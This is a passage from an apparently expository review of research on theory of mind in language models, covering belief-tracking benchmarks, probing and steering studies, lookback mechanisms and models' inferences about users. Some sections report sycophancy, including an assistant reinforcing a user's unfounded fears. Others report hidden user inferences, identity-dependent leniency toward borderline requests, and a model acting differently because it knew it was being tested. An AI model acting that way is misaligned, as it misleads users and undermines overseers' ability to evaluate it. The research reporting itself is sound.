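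GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the standard stories about moved objects, but 0% on versions with transparent containers and 0% on versions with "in" changed to "on". An older model, text-davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two variations. Newer models had therefore become better at the familiar story and worse at these variations, as we would expect if they had learned the story's usual ending more firmly.

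Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why training might have this effect. First, people rarely write down the obvious, so stories in which someone sees popcorn and believes it is popcorn are rare. Second, training for helpfulness may lead a model to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a useless label.

A model's training data may also include the test itself. OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on some data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call *training away*. A company may train its model further on users' questions, including ones the model got wrong. The model's scores would then improve even if its way of answering stayed the same. A machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table would improve in the same way if someone added each problem it missed. Hu and colleagues recommend testing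 open models that nobody can update between tests.

### Too many false beliefs

Reasoning models still tend to give the answer that fits the familiar story. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores from a 2025 paper by Hyunwoo Kim and others, *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. One of its benchmarks is a reworded version of ToMi, with separate scores for questions about false and true beliefs.

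| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

GPT-4o tended to assume that characters knew the truth. The two OpenAI reasoning models often made the opposite error, attributing a false belief to someone who was not mistaken. o3-mini's average was less than five points above GPT-4o's, although its false-belief scores alone would make it look as if it had solved the problem.

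More reasoning lowered o3-mini's true-belief score from 65.5% at low effort to 28.5% at high effort, but raised o1's from 37% to 49%. On one of the flower stories, de Haan and colleagues quote Claude's written reasoning, which describes the problem as "a classic false belief task" before giving the old location. A model that recognizes the type of story may stop checking whether the character is mistaken.

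The same source also reports that the reasoning model o1-preview got 44.4% of FANToM's all-or-nothing sets right, compared with 11.1% for GPT-4o. A model that always assumed people were mistaken would be unlikely to reach 44%, because some questions are about who does know something. But graduate students got about twice as many sets right as o1-preview.

### Stories built to make a model fail

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that writes new stories and searches for ones that a given model fails on. A language model first generates a setting with characters, rooms and objects. The program then builds a plot from a fixed list of actions, such as leaving a room, moving an apple, telling someone a secret or watching unseen. After each action, it updates a record of the facts and of what each character believes, so it can work out the correct answers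 without a language model. A person checked the answers to 100 questions and found 99 correct.

The program extends its plots three actions at a time and tests the target model on each unfinished story *s*. It prefers to continue stories with a low value of

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

where *g* is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The second term, *h*, is higher when few random continuations would meet the researchers' requirements, such as the number of people in the story. The search therefore favours stories that confuse the model and can still become the kind of story the researchers want.

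GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on one type of story, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on another. The program chose these stories because the models failed on them, so the scores are a poor measure of how often the models fail in general. In a broader sample of questions about beliefs, GPT-4o scored 61% on stories selected to be hard for it and 74% on stories selected to be hard for another model, Mixtral.

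Sclar and colleagues also found that the models had more trouble with facts than with differences in belief. Some of their questions have the same answer for every character, so a model only has to follow events to answer them. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions where the characters' beliefs differ. A model that has lost track of the apple can't reliably say where Anne thinks it is, but its mistake doesn't show that it confuses her belief with the facts.

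Their training experiment shows that a benchmark score can rise without a general improvement. After they trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 examples from the program, its score on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%, but its score on FANToM's strict sets stayed below 1%. The researchers think the FANToM score stayed low because that benchmark's conversations are much longer than the training stories. Even so, publishing only the ToMi score would have made the model look far better at tracking beliefs than it was.

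Sclar and colleagues tested only models available in 2024. Their program could search for weaknesses in later models, but a new search would produce different stories, so the scores would not be directly comparable with GPT-4o's.

### Right answers without a causal model

A model might answer every question correctly by using many separate rules of thumb instead of one account of how beliefs and desires produce actions. Muchovej and colleagues used two small invented worlds to test whether GPT-4o has such an account.

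In the first, Jason stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The model has to predict which container he will open. He should choose the nearby box unless he believes that it holds only fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds something he likes.

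The box is the right answer in 85% of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, but GPT-4o did not simply choose it every time. Its predictions agreed best with a set of rules that took account of Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking, and less well with sets that left any of these out.

The second world has the same logic but a different subject. Jason is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and he has beliefs about what kind each one is. The earlier film corresponds to the box, the later film to the basket, and waiting to walking. If GPT-4o applied one theory to both worlds, the correlation between its predictions in the two should have been close to 1. It was only 0.48.

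GPT-4o also did the task in reverse, inferring from Jason's action what he believed or wanted. Its inferences about beliefs were fairly consistent between the two worlds, with a correlation of 0.78, but for desires the correlation was only 0.18.

These comparisons assume that the two worlds are equivalent. But waiting 85 minutes for a film is a much bigger inconvenience than crossing a room, and someone with a good theory of mind might predict that Jason would sit through a romance to avoid the wait. The study didn't test people on the film version, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from this difference.

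The consistency measure avoids the problem because it compares GPT-4o's answers only within the same world. Suppose Jason likes only apples and walks to the basket. GPT-4o infers what he must have believed about the two containers. The researchers then look up what GPT-4o predicts Jason will do if he has exactly those beliefs. If it predicts that he will open the box instead, its explanation of his action contradicts its prediction.

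They also used a stricter version based on Bayes' rule:

*P*(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ *P*(*a*, *n* | *m*) · *P*(*m*)

Here *m* is the mental state to infer, *a* is the action and *n* is the mental states already given. Under the rule, a belief is more probable if it was likely to begin with and if it would have led Jason to do what he did. The researchers applied the rule to GPT-4o's own predictions to calculate what the model should have inferred, and compared this with what it did infer.

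GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both measures in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but the two could be related without agreeing perfectly. The contradictions are still evidence against a single causal model.

It is still unclear whether newer models have the same weakness. The study, first published in 2025, tested only GPT-4o and took its predictions from next-token probabilities, so the model could not reason before answering. The researchers expected other models to perform similarly because language models have struggled to recover causal models from statistical patterns. A reasoning model could work through Jason's options in writing, which might make its answers more consistent, but it might also contradict itself in new ways, as the results on true beliefs suggest.

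### Matching people's answers and matching their methods

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "theory of mind" in two senses. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people about what someone believes, and others mean that it reaches those answers by the same computation. Most evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns the answers, while critics have used altered stories to investigate the computation, so both sides can be right about the same model.

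To show why matching answers isn't enough, they describe a robot that takes the mirror test. In this test, psychologists check whether a child or an animal recognizes its reflection by putting a red mark on its forehead and seeing whether it touches the mark. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but nobody would conclude that the test is useless for children.

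This also answers a dilemma that Kosinski posed, in which we must either accept that models that pass have theory of mind or admit that the tests don't measure it. Ullman rejects both options. We can trust a test for children because we know other things about how children learn and how much they have been exposed to, and we can doubt the same result from a machine that has read vastly more text. The debate has continued in *PNAS*, the journal that published Kosinski's study, with a July 2025 letter by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*

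Hu and colleagues prefer to test the computation behind a system's answers. They suggest training a system on one kind of situation and testing it on another that follows the same principle. For example, a system might learn that someone crosses a bridge to avoid walking around a pit, and then have to predict that someone will go through a hole in a wall rather than walk around it.

The same answers can come from different methods, but a model doesn't need to use the human method to track beliefs. A pocket calculator multiplies differently from a schoolchild, but it still multiplies, because its method works for new numbers. A partner model's method likewise needs to be general. Psychologists also disagree about what the human method is. People may reason from a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go directly from visible cues to mental states.

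### Which objections still hold in 2026

Most of Ullman's trivial changes are no longer enough to make a language model fail. GPT-5 has also done well on a more sensitive test, reported in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experiment looked for the *curse of knowledge*, people's tendency to let what they know affect their estimates of what others believe. The models had to state how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. In every condition, and even with little reasoning, GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the object's real location. GPT-4o gave the right container between 43% and about 77%, depending on the condition. GPT-4o's failures on other tests therefore may not apply to its successors.

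Models may still struggle to track beliefs in longer conversations. In *Jev-ToM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered 97.7% of FANToM's control questions correctly but only 24.2% of its belief questions. However, GPT-3.5, from 2023, scored 35.2% on the same belief questions, and Luna scored 80.3% on belief questions from ToMATO. OpenAI's models probably did not get worse at tracking beliefs in three years, so Luna's low score may depend on the format of the questions or on how the model had to answer.

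The objection that models rely on shortcuts is the hardest to dismiss. Developers have had years to train on the published tests and their variations, and outsiders usually can't check whether they did. A model can also score high on false-belief tests by treating everyone as mistaken. It is less clear whether models lack a single causal account of behaviour, because the main evidence that they do comes from one model that answered without reasoning.

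A more convincing test would use new stories in matched pairs, where one small change decides whether the character is mistaken. The model would get credit only for answering both correctly. The test should also vary how the character finds out the truth, since a model may have learned that leaving the room causes false beliefs without learning that a phone call or a glance through a window can correct them. People should take the same test, so that a badly written story doesn't count as a failure of the model.

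## How characters' beliefs are encoded inside the network

Test scores don't show how a model arrives at its answers. Researchers can investigate this directly in open-weight models by reading and changing the hidden states.

### Reading two points of view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token.

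They then trained linear probes on each head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was true. Probes on many heads, especially in the middle layers, predicted whether the statement was true. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

A superficial cue could not easily produce that second result. Noor would accept a statement naming oat milk only if she missed the swap, and one naming almond milk only if she saw it. The probe would perform at chance on a head that carried only the statement or only the words "does not see", so some heads must combine the two.

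To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers steered the heads that the probes had read best:

new output = old output + *α* · *σ* · *θ*

Here *θ* is the direction the probe learned, *σ* is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and *α* sets the strength of the push. They then asked ordinary two-option questions about stories from BigToM, the benchmark that includes Noor's story.

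| Model and direction of the push | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no push | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, "the character thinks it is true" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B, "the character thinks it is true, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no push | 73% | 47% | 37% |
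| DeepSeek-7B, "the character thinks it is true, but it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column matters most because if steering had only made Mistral treat every character as mistaken, its false-belief score would have risen, but it would not have got both versions right in any pair. Mistral probably already encoded who had seen what, but a strong bias towards the facts overrode this information until steering offset the bias. In DeepSeek, steering mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

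The direction also had some effect on questions that Zhu and colleagues had not trained it on. Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40% at predicting what a mistaken character would do, and from 22% to 38% at inferring a mistaken belief from an action. But its accuracy at inferring the matching true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

Probe results also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that belief representations are more reliable in larger and instruction-tuned models. Representations of what is true stay fairly stable under rewording, but those of another person's belief shift even with changes that should make no difference. Some of the brittleness in test answers may therefore begin in the hidden states.

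### The lookback mechanism

A probe can show that a belief is readable from a model's activations, but not how the model computed it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the whole computation from story to answer, mainly in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

In one example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When the prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee".

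The mechanism uses two copies of a label. One copy, which Prakash and colleagues call the *address*, stays at an earlier token, next to information that the model may need, which they call the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. The model finds the payload by matching the pointer to the address, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the owner's half of a ticket to the half pinned to the coat.

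Attention does the matching. A head at a later token *t* gives each earlier token *s* a weight

*w*(*t* → *s*) ∝ exp(**q**ₜ · **k**ₛ / √*d*)

where **q**ₜ is a query vector that the head computes from the later token's hidden state, **k**ₛ is a key vector from the earlier one, and *d* is the length of these vectors. If the pointer in the query matches the address in the key, the product is large and the head copies information mostly from that token. Prakash and colleagues call this retrieval a *lookback*.

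The labels on the tickets are *ordering IDs*, which record whether something came first or second among things of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer get the label "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee get "second".

While reading the story, the model copies the labels of each character and object to the token for the drink. The token "coffee" then has the address "second character, second object" and the payload "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt, where they form a pointer. This pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this step the *binding lookback*.

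At this point the last token holds the drink's position in the order but not yet its name. In the *answer lookback*, the model uses "second drink" as a new pointer to find the token with that label and retrieve the word "coffee". If the question had been about Carla and the bottle, no drink would have had the address "second character, first object", so the right answer would have been "unknown".

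### Testing each step

The researchers tested this account by running the model on two versions of a story and copying the hidden state of a chosen token from the second run into the first. They then checked whether the model's answer changed as the account predicts. They repeated each test on 80 pairs of stories, one layer at a time.

For the answer lookback, the second version reverses the order and changes the drinks, so that Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the hidden state of the prompt's last token from this version into the first. From about layer 56 onwards, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", which means the word had already reached the last token.

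Between layers 34 and 52, the same swap changed the answer to "beer". That answer is wrong in both versions, but it follows from the account, because the copied state contains "first drink", which means tea in the second version and beer in the original. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because it would be hard to explain if the last token had carried the name of a drink in those layers.

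To test the binding lookback, the researchers used a second version with the same two sentences in reverse order. They copied the states of "beer" and "coffee" from one version to the same words in the other, which swapped the words' labels without changing the words themselves. The question about Carla then led to the token "beer", and the model gave that answer. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38.

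They also checked that the labels originate at the character and object names. They replaced the states of these tokens with those from a version of the story in the opposite order, while keeping the states of the drink tokens fixed. Carla now had the label "first", so the model answered the question about her with "beer". The swap had this effect in layers 20 to 34. When they let the drink tokens change too, the answer usually stayed the same, because both copies of each label had changed together.

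### When one character can see the other

Bob has no belief about what is in Carla's cup, so the right answer to a question about his belief is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer becomes "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this. The model assigns a *visibility ID* to the sentence about who can see whom. It keeps one copy of the ID there and sends another to the tokens that follow. When the two copies match, the later tokens receive information about Carla, which the model can use to answer the question about Bob.

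The researchers tested this by taking a story in which Bob could not see Carla and copying in states from a story in which the observer could see the other character. Replacing the states of the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Replacing the states of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. This fits the account, since replacing only one of two pieces of information that must match breaks the match.

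The information this lookback retrieves is less clear. When the researchers stopped the visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, the effect weakened, which suggests that the payload is Carla's ordering ID. They could not confirm this because the story had only two characters.

### How far the mechanism reaches

Prakash and colleagues found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but they had selected these models for their good performance on the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% of questions correctly when neither character could see the other, but only 31% when the story specified who could see whom. With three characters, all three selected models could handle stories in which no character could see another, but none reliably solved stories that specified who could see whom. The handling of visibility, which matters most for theory of mind,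 is therefore the least robust part of the mechanism.

The restaurant stories also contain no false beliefs. Each character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it, so a record of who filled which container would be enough to answer the questions. To include false beliefs, the researchers used BigToM and found similar steps at similar layers of Llama-3-70B. They could not repeat all their tests on BigToM because changing one element of a story often makes the rest incoherent.

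The labels also occupied different parts of the hidden state in the two sets of stories. A direction learned from stories about drinks in a restaurant may therefore have little effect in a conversation about an oven, even if the model processes both in the same general way.

The prompt also included the rule that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action. GPT-4 often failed to make a similar inference in the study by Pi and colleagues. The lookbacks explain how a model can apply this rule, but not whether it would do so without the instruction.

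### Choosing between a belief and the facts

When a character is mistaken, the model has to keep what the character believes separate from what is true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how models do this, using pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The study used three families of open models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters in the main experiments.

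Researchers searched for a small part of the hidden state that controls which colour the model names. Copying this part, which they call the *value slot*, from a story about a red cup into one about a blue cup changes the model's answer to red. A slot they found using questions about beliefs also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect. The slot therefore holds a colour without marking it as a character's belief.

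The model chooses between belief and reality at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call the *router*. They took the relevant part of the hidden state from a context about someone's belief about a different object, in a different colour, and copied it into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. In every case, the model instead answered with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and it never named the other object's colour.

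Another test removed the router's directions from the hidden state without inserting anything. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. This is better evidence than a swap that the model normally uses the router, because a swap can introduce a combination of values that would never occur in an ordinary run.

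Their study also shows how a probe can mislead. At the word for the colour in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the slot that controls the answer works the same way whether the colour belongs to Anna's belief or to reality. A linear probe on that word could still tell the two cases apart with 100% accuracy, which was easy because "believes" or "in reality" comes just before the colour. A researcher with only the probe result might have concluded that the model separates Anna's belief from the facts at that word.

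The text may state the belief stored in the slot, as with Anna, or the model may have to infer it, as when Carol sees one person paint a cup blue but misses another painting it red. Changing whom Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. When the text had stated the belief, adding a remark about who saw what left the answer unchanged. In the base models, a slot found using one kind of belief, stated or inferred, also largely controlled the other.

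Sahin and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers. The heads that respond when a belief or a photograph has gone out of date are mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieve the answer are mostly in layers 36 to 46. When the researchers changed both whether a belief was out of date and what the answer was, the pattern of effects across heads closely matched the sum of the patterns for each change alone, with a correlation of 0.98.

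They suggest that the two accounts may describe parts of one process, in which the earlier heads select the old or the current value and a lookback fetches it. That seems plausible, but nobody has yet tested the two together. Sahin and colleagues point out that when a story has only two locations, it is hard to tell a pointer to the old location from a simple push towards one of two answers. Their belief stories also followed only three templates, and they have not checked whether the same heads matter in the more varied plots of Sclar and colleagues, where models often fail.

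### Are any parts specific to beliefs?

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied this question through a model's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. They estimated which parameters most influenced answers to belief stories and excluded those that also mattered most for ordinary text. They then replaced the remaining few, about one in 100,000 of the model's parameters, with average values.

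Llama-3-8B's average score on belief stories fell from 62% to 49%, while random changes had no such effect. But the researchers tried many amounts of damage and reported the one that lowered each model's score most, so the typical effect is smaller than these figures suggest.

The averages also obscure changes in opposite directions. Damaging the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B raised its score on false beliefs about a container's contents from 87.5% to 96%, but lowered its score on stories where the container was open from 41% to 17%. The damaged model was more likely to treat people as mistaken, even when they could see the contents.

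The damage also made models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues trace this to the way most of these models encode the positions of words. Jamba, a model that does not use this method, showed no loss. If lookbacks depend on what came first and second, damage to a model's handling of word order might well disrupt them, along with many other abilities. The study therefore fits the view that models track beliefs with general-purpose mechanisms.

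Some of the components that help models track characters' beliefs form during pretraining, before any chat training. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that proposes and tests explanations of how models work. The system identified attention heads that help a model distinguish facts it has learned from beliefs that the prompt attributes to someone. These heads formed in Pythia-1B, a small model that has had only pretraining, and their effects changed during training in step with the model's ability to make the distinction.

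Post-training may still greatly affect how well a model uses the representations it already has. In tests by Prakash and colleagues, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B answered 43% of the questions correctly when the story specified who could see whom, and the instruction-tuned version answered 91% correctly. Some of that gain could come from the tuned model following instructions better.

These studies include few reasoning models. Wu and colleagues tested two small ones, trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, and their scores fell by 6 and 8 points after the damage. No one traced how such a model's hidden states change while it works out a belief in writing. A long written answer might partly replace the lookbacks, since the model can write "Carla did not see the beer" and then read its own sentence. Outsiders cannot run these experiments on closed models such as GPT-6.2 because they cannot access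 the hidden states.

### From a character to the user

A chatbot that tracks Carla's belief about a cup may not track what its user believes. Prakash and colleagues found ordering IDs attached to names in a story, but many users never give a name, and some never write "I". The stories also include what each character did and saw, but our baker mentions a pale loaf and leaves out the misread dial. A model would first have to infer that there is a mistaken belief to track.

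A conversation also changes as it goes on, partly because of what the model writes. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) makes this point about belief tests in general. A fixed story gives every model the same evidence, but in a live exchange each move affects what the other side does next and what the model can learn from it.

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on records of a hide-and-seek game between two players. When they gave it the opponent's actual beliefs, its choices matched the best response 96% of the time, up from 67%. When GPT-5.4 had to infer those beliefs from earlier moves and write them down before predicting the next one, its predictions did not reliably improve. This was a small behavioural test of one model and did not examine its hidden states. But the test separates using a belief from discovering it, and studies of hidden states have mostly explained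 how models use beliefs that a story states or makes easy to infer.

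## Inferring who the user is and what the user knows

Users often ask a chatbot a question without introducing themselves. The chatbot's information about them has to come from their messages, from account details that the software adds, or from what the model learned in training about users in general.

### Traits in the hidden states

A chat model can infer a user's traits even if nobody trained it to. In pretraining texts, someone who mentions grandchildren is more likely to bring up a pension than a maths exam, so a network that infers age from such details makes better predictions. When the same network processes a chat, its attention heads can combine these details at the end of the user's message, where the reply begins.

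In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from 2023. They needed conversations with users whose traits they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given trait. They trained two sets of linear probes on the resulting 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait. For the *reading probes*, they added a prompt to ask the model about the user and used the hidden state after it. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate. The *control probes* used the hidden state at the end of the user's message and were 91% to 96% accurate.

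The researchers then built a dashboard that showed the readings beside the chat and updated them after each message. The Berkman Klein Center's *black box* (2025) describes how "Hi, how are you?" might move the age reading from child to adolescent or adult, while mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult. Users could also set a trait themselves. The software then steered the model's hidden states towards that trait, which changed its answers. In a study with 19 people, participants liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control.

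In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words and short letter sequences, to test how much of the probes' accuracy depended on the language model.

| Trait | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

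Garg calls the wording-only score the *floor* and the best score that the full input could support the *ceiling*. The useful number is how far a probe gets from one to the other:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 100%, the reading probe for gender covers about a quarter of the gap. But the gap is only eight points, so a small error in either score would change *U* greatly. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison, in which no reading probe is clearly better than the word counts and every control probe is slightly worse.

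The role-played users were probably too easy to classify. When Garg trained his classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90%. The classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when playing a type of user, such as a teenager.

Garg does not conclude that Llama lacks a user model. Any reader has to infer a stranger's age from wording, so we should expect wording to predict it. But the probe would score the same whether the hidden state merely preserved the revealing words or combined them into a guess about the user. The change in the model's answers under steering is better evidence of a user model.

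### Reading the model's own guesses

Another problem with using real chats is that researchers usually don't know who the users were. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoid this by studying what the model guesses about them, whether or not the guess is right. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user, such as income, education and emotional state. They varied the order of the options and recorded the probability of each answer.

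They then used two copies of the model. The first copy reads the conversation, and a trained matrix **A** compresses its hidden state **h** into a list of 128 numbers, the user vector:

**v** = **Ah**

The second copy sees only a question about the user. Another trained matrix, **B**, adds the user vector to its hidden state **h**′:

new **h**′ = **h**′ + **Bv**

Training adjusts the two matrices until the second copy gives the same answers as a model that has read the conversation. The second copy never sees the conversation, so everything it gets right about the user must have come through those 128 numbers.

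The researchers could then change a guess by moving the user vector from the average for one value of a trait towards the average for another. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the answer to the new value 78% of the time. Steering the ordinary hidden states by the same amount worked 21% of the time, and a random change 13%. But steering one trait also changed the answers about the other 12 traits 37% of the time. The method worked less well in Qwen3-8B, where it was only about twice as effective as a random change.

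Changing what the model inferred about a user also affected its ordinary replies. When the researchers lowered a user's inferred income from middle to low, the model recommended cheaper travel. This looks like adaptation to the user. Writing a different user vector into the model also changed the protagonist of a story it was asked to write, which is harder to interpret. The model may have been fitting the story to its reader, or the vector may have represented a trait without specifying that it was the user's. Steele and colleagues similarly found that the model they studied stored colours in the same place whether they were part of a belief or of reality.

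Holmov and colleagues also tested whether artificial users are a good substitute for real ones. They trained probes on messages that opened with an explicit cue about the user, as in some earlier research. These probes had F₁ scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 when predicting the guesses models made from ordinary text. Probes trained on those guesses scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. Some of the drop for the first set of probes may reflect the change of target, from a trait the researchers had assigned to one the model had guessed. The "natural" collection also had more adversarial prompts (about 31,000) than real chats (about 27,000). Even so, a dashboard trained on role-played users may well be inaccurate for real ones.

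Asking about a trait can also produce a guess the model would not otherwise have made. A model that has to choose between low, middle and high income will produce probabilities for all three, even if income would never have influenced its reply. Decoders that describe hidden states in free text don't limit the answer to preset options. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describe a decoder that turns a Claude model's hidden states into text, from which a second network reconstructs those states. The text sometimes mentions the user's gender or other traits. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in the text is true of the hidden state.

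### How a guess about the user changes the answer

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with what the user seems to think. It doesn't always require a partner model. If a user writes "I'm sure this poem is excellent", the chatbot can agree by repeating a word from the prompt. But if the user only hints at an opinion, the chatbot has to infer it before agreeing.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, an AI research lab, trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its hidden states. They give the example of an assistant that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. The decoders outperformed asking the model directly, so a model's hidden states may encode inferences about the user that the model doesn't report. The decoders' outputs also predicted how the model's behaviour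 would change when the researchers edited its internal states.

A user's traits can influence the opinions a model expresses as well as its recommendations. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) compared the values that models expressed to users of different ages and levels of education. The larger the age gap between two groups of users, the more the models' answers differed. This pattern was more consistent when the model inferred age from a dialogue than when it received a written profile.

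The most detailed recent measurements, in *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), concern named people. The researchers studied Claude Code, a programming assistant that gives the model the email address of the user's account. They created 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The model saw the person's name, email address and occupation, then did tasks unrelated to the person. The researchers compared each person's results with the average for ordinary Americans.

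When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It also graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average effects are small, but some individuals had much larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident that it would act as it had said and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

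The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. In tests of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident about their own behaviour with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The models seldom mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. In the main experiment, a language model that checked Claude's reasoning found a mention in 0.84% of trials.

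The experiment shows that the user's identity matters, but not whether the effect is sycophancy. Claude did not flatter these users, and its grades and confidence were lower, but AI safety researchers may prefer a model that doubts itself, so the humility could be a way of pleasing them. It could equally come from the cautious tone of the texts in which such names appear.

### Is the other party a person, a model or a test?

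Language models increasingly talk to one another as well as to people. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, use the term *interlocutor awareness* for a model's ability to infer the identity and characteristics of its partner. They showed nine models single responses, such as solutions to maths problems, news summaries and answers to moral questions. The responses were written by models from five families, and the nine models had to choose the family of each writer from a list.

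Models were best at identifying their own family, moderately good at recognising GPT, and poor at recognising most others. Familiarity helped, with accuracy at 33.8% for models released before the identifying model's training cutoff and 14.9% for those released after it.

Many models correctly identified more than 90% of the texts from their own family, but a model that always named its own family would identify all of them. F₁ scores, which also count texts wrongly attributed to the family, were much lower. On maths solutions, for example, GPT models scored only 0.37 for their own family.

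Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models to pick the author of each text from a list of all ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the models' answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with the most famous developers. GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released.

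A model can also ask questions to work out who its partner is. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), a model questioned a partner that was either another copy of itself or a different model told to imitate it. If the questioner identifies its partner correctly with probability *p*, its advantage over guessing is *p* − ½. The questioners looked for familiar turns of phrase and posed problems in science and logic.

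In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 questioned Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replied that it was putting on a performance because it knew it was being tested. Claude judged this reply typical of a Claude model and wrongly identified its partner as itself. Nine models ranked similarly in these games and on ordinary benchmarks. This makes the games interesting as a measure of ability, but it also suggests that they test imitation and problem-solving as well as recognition of the partner.

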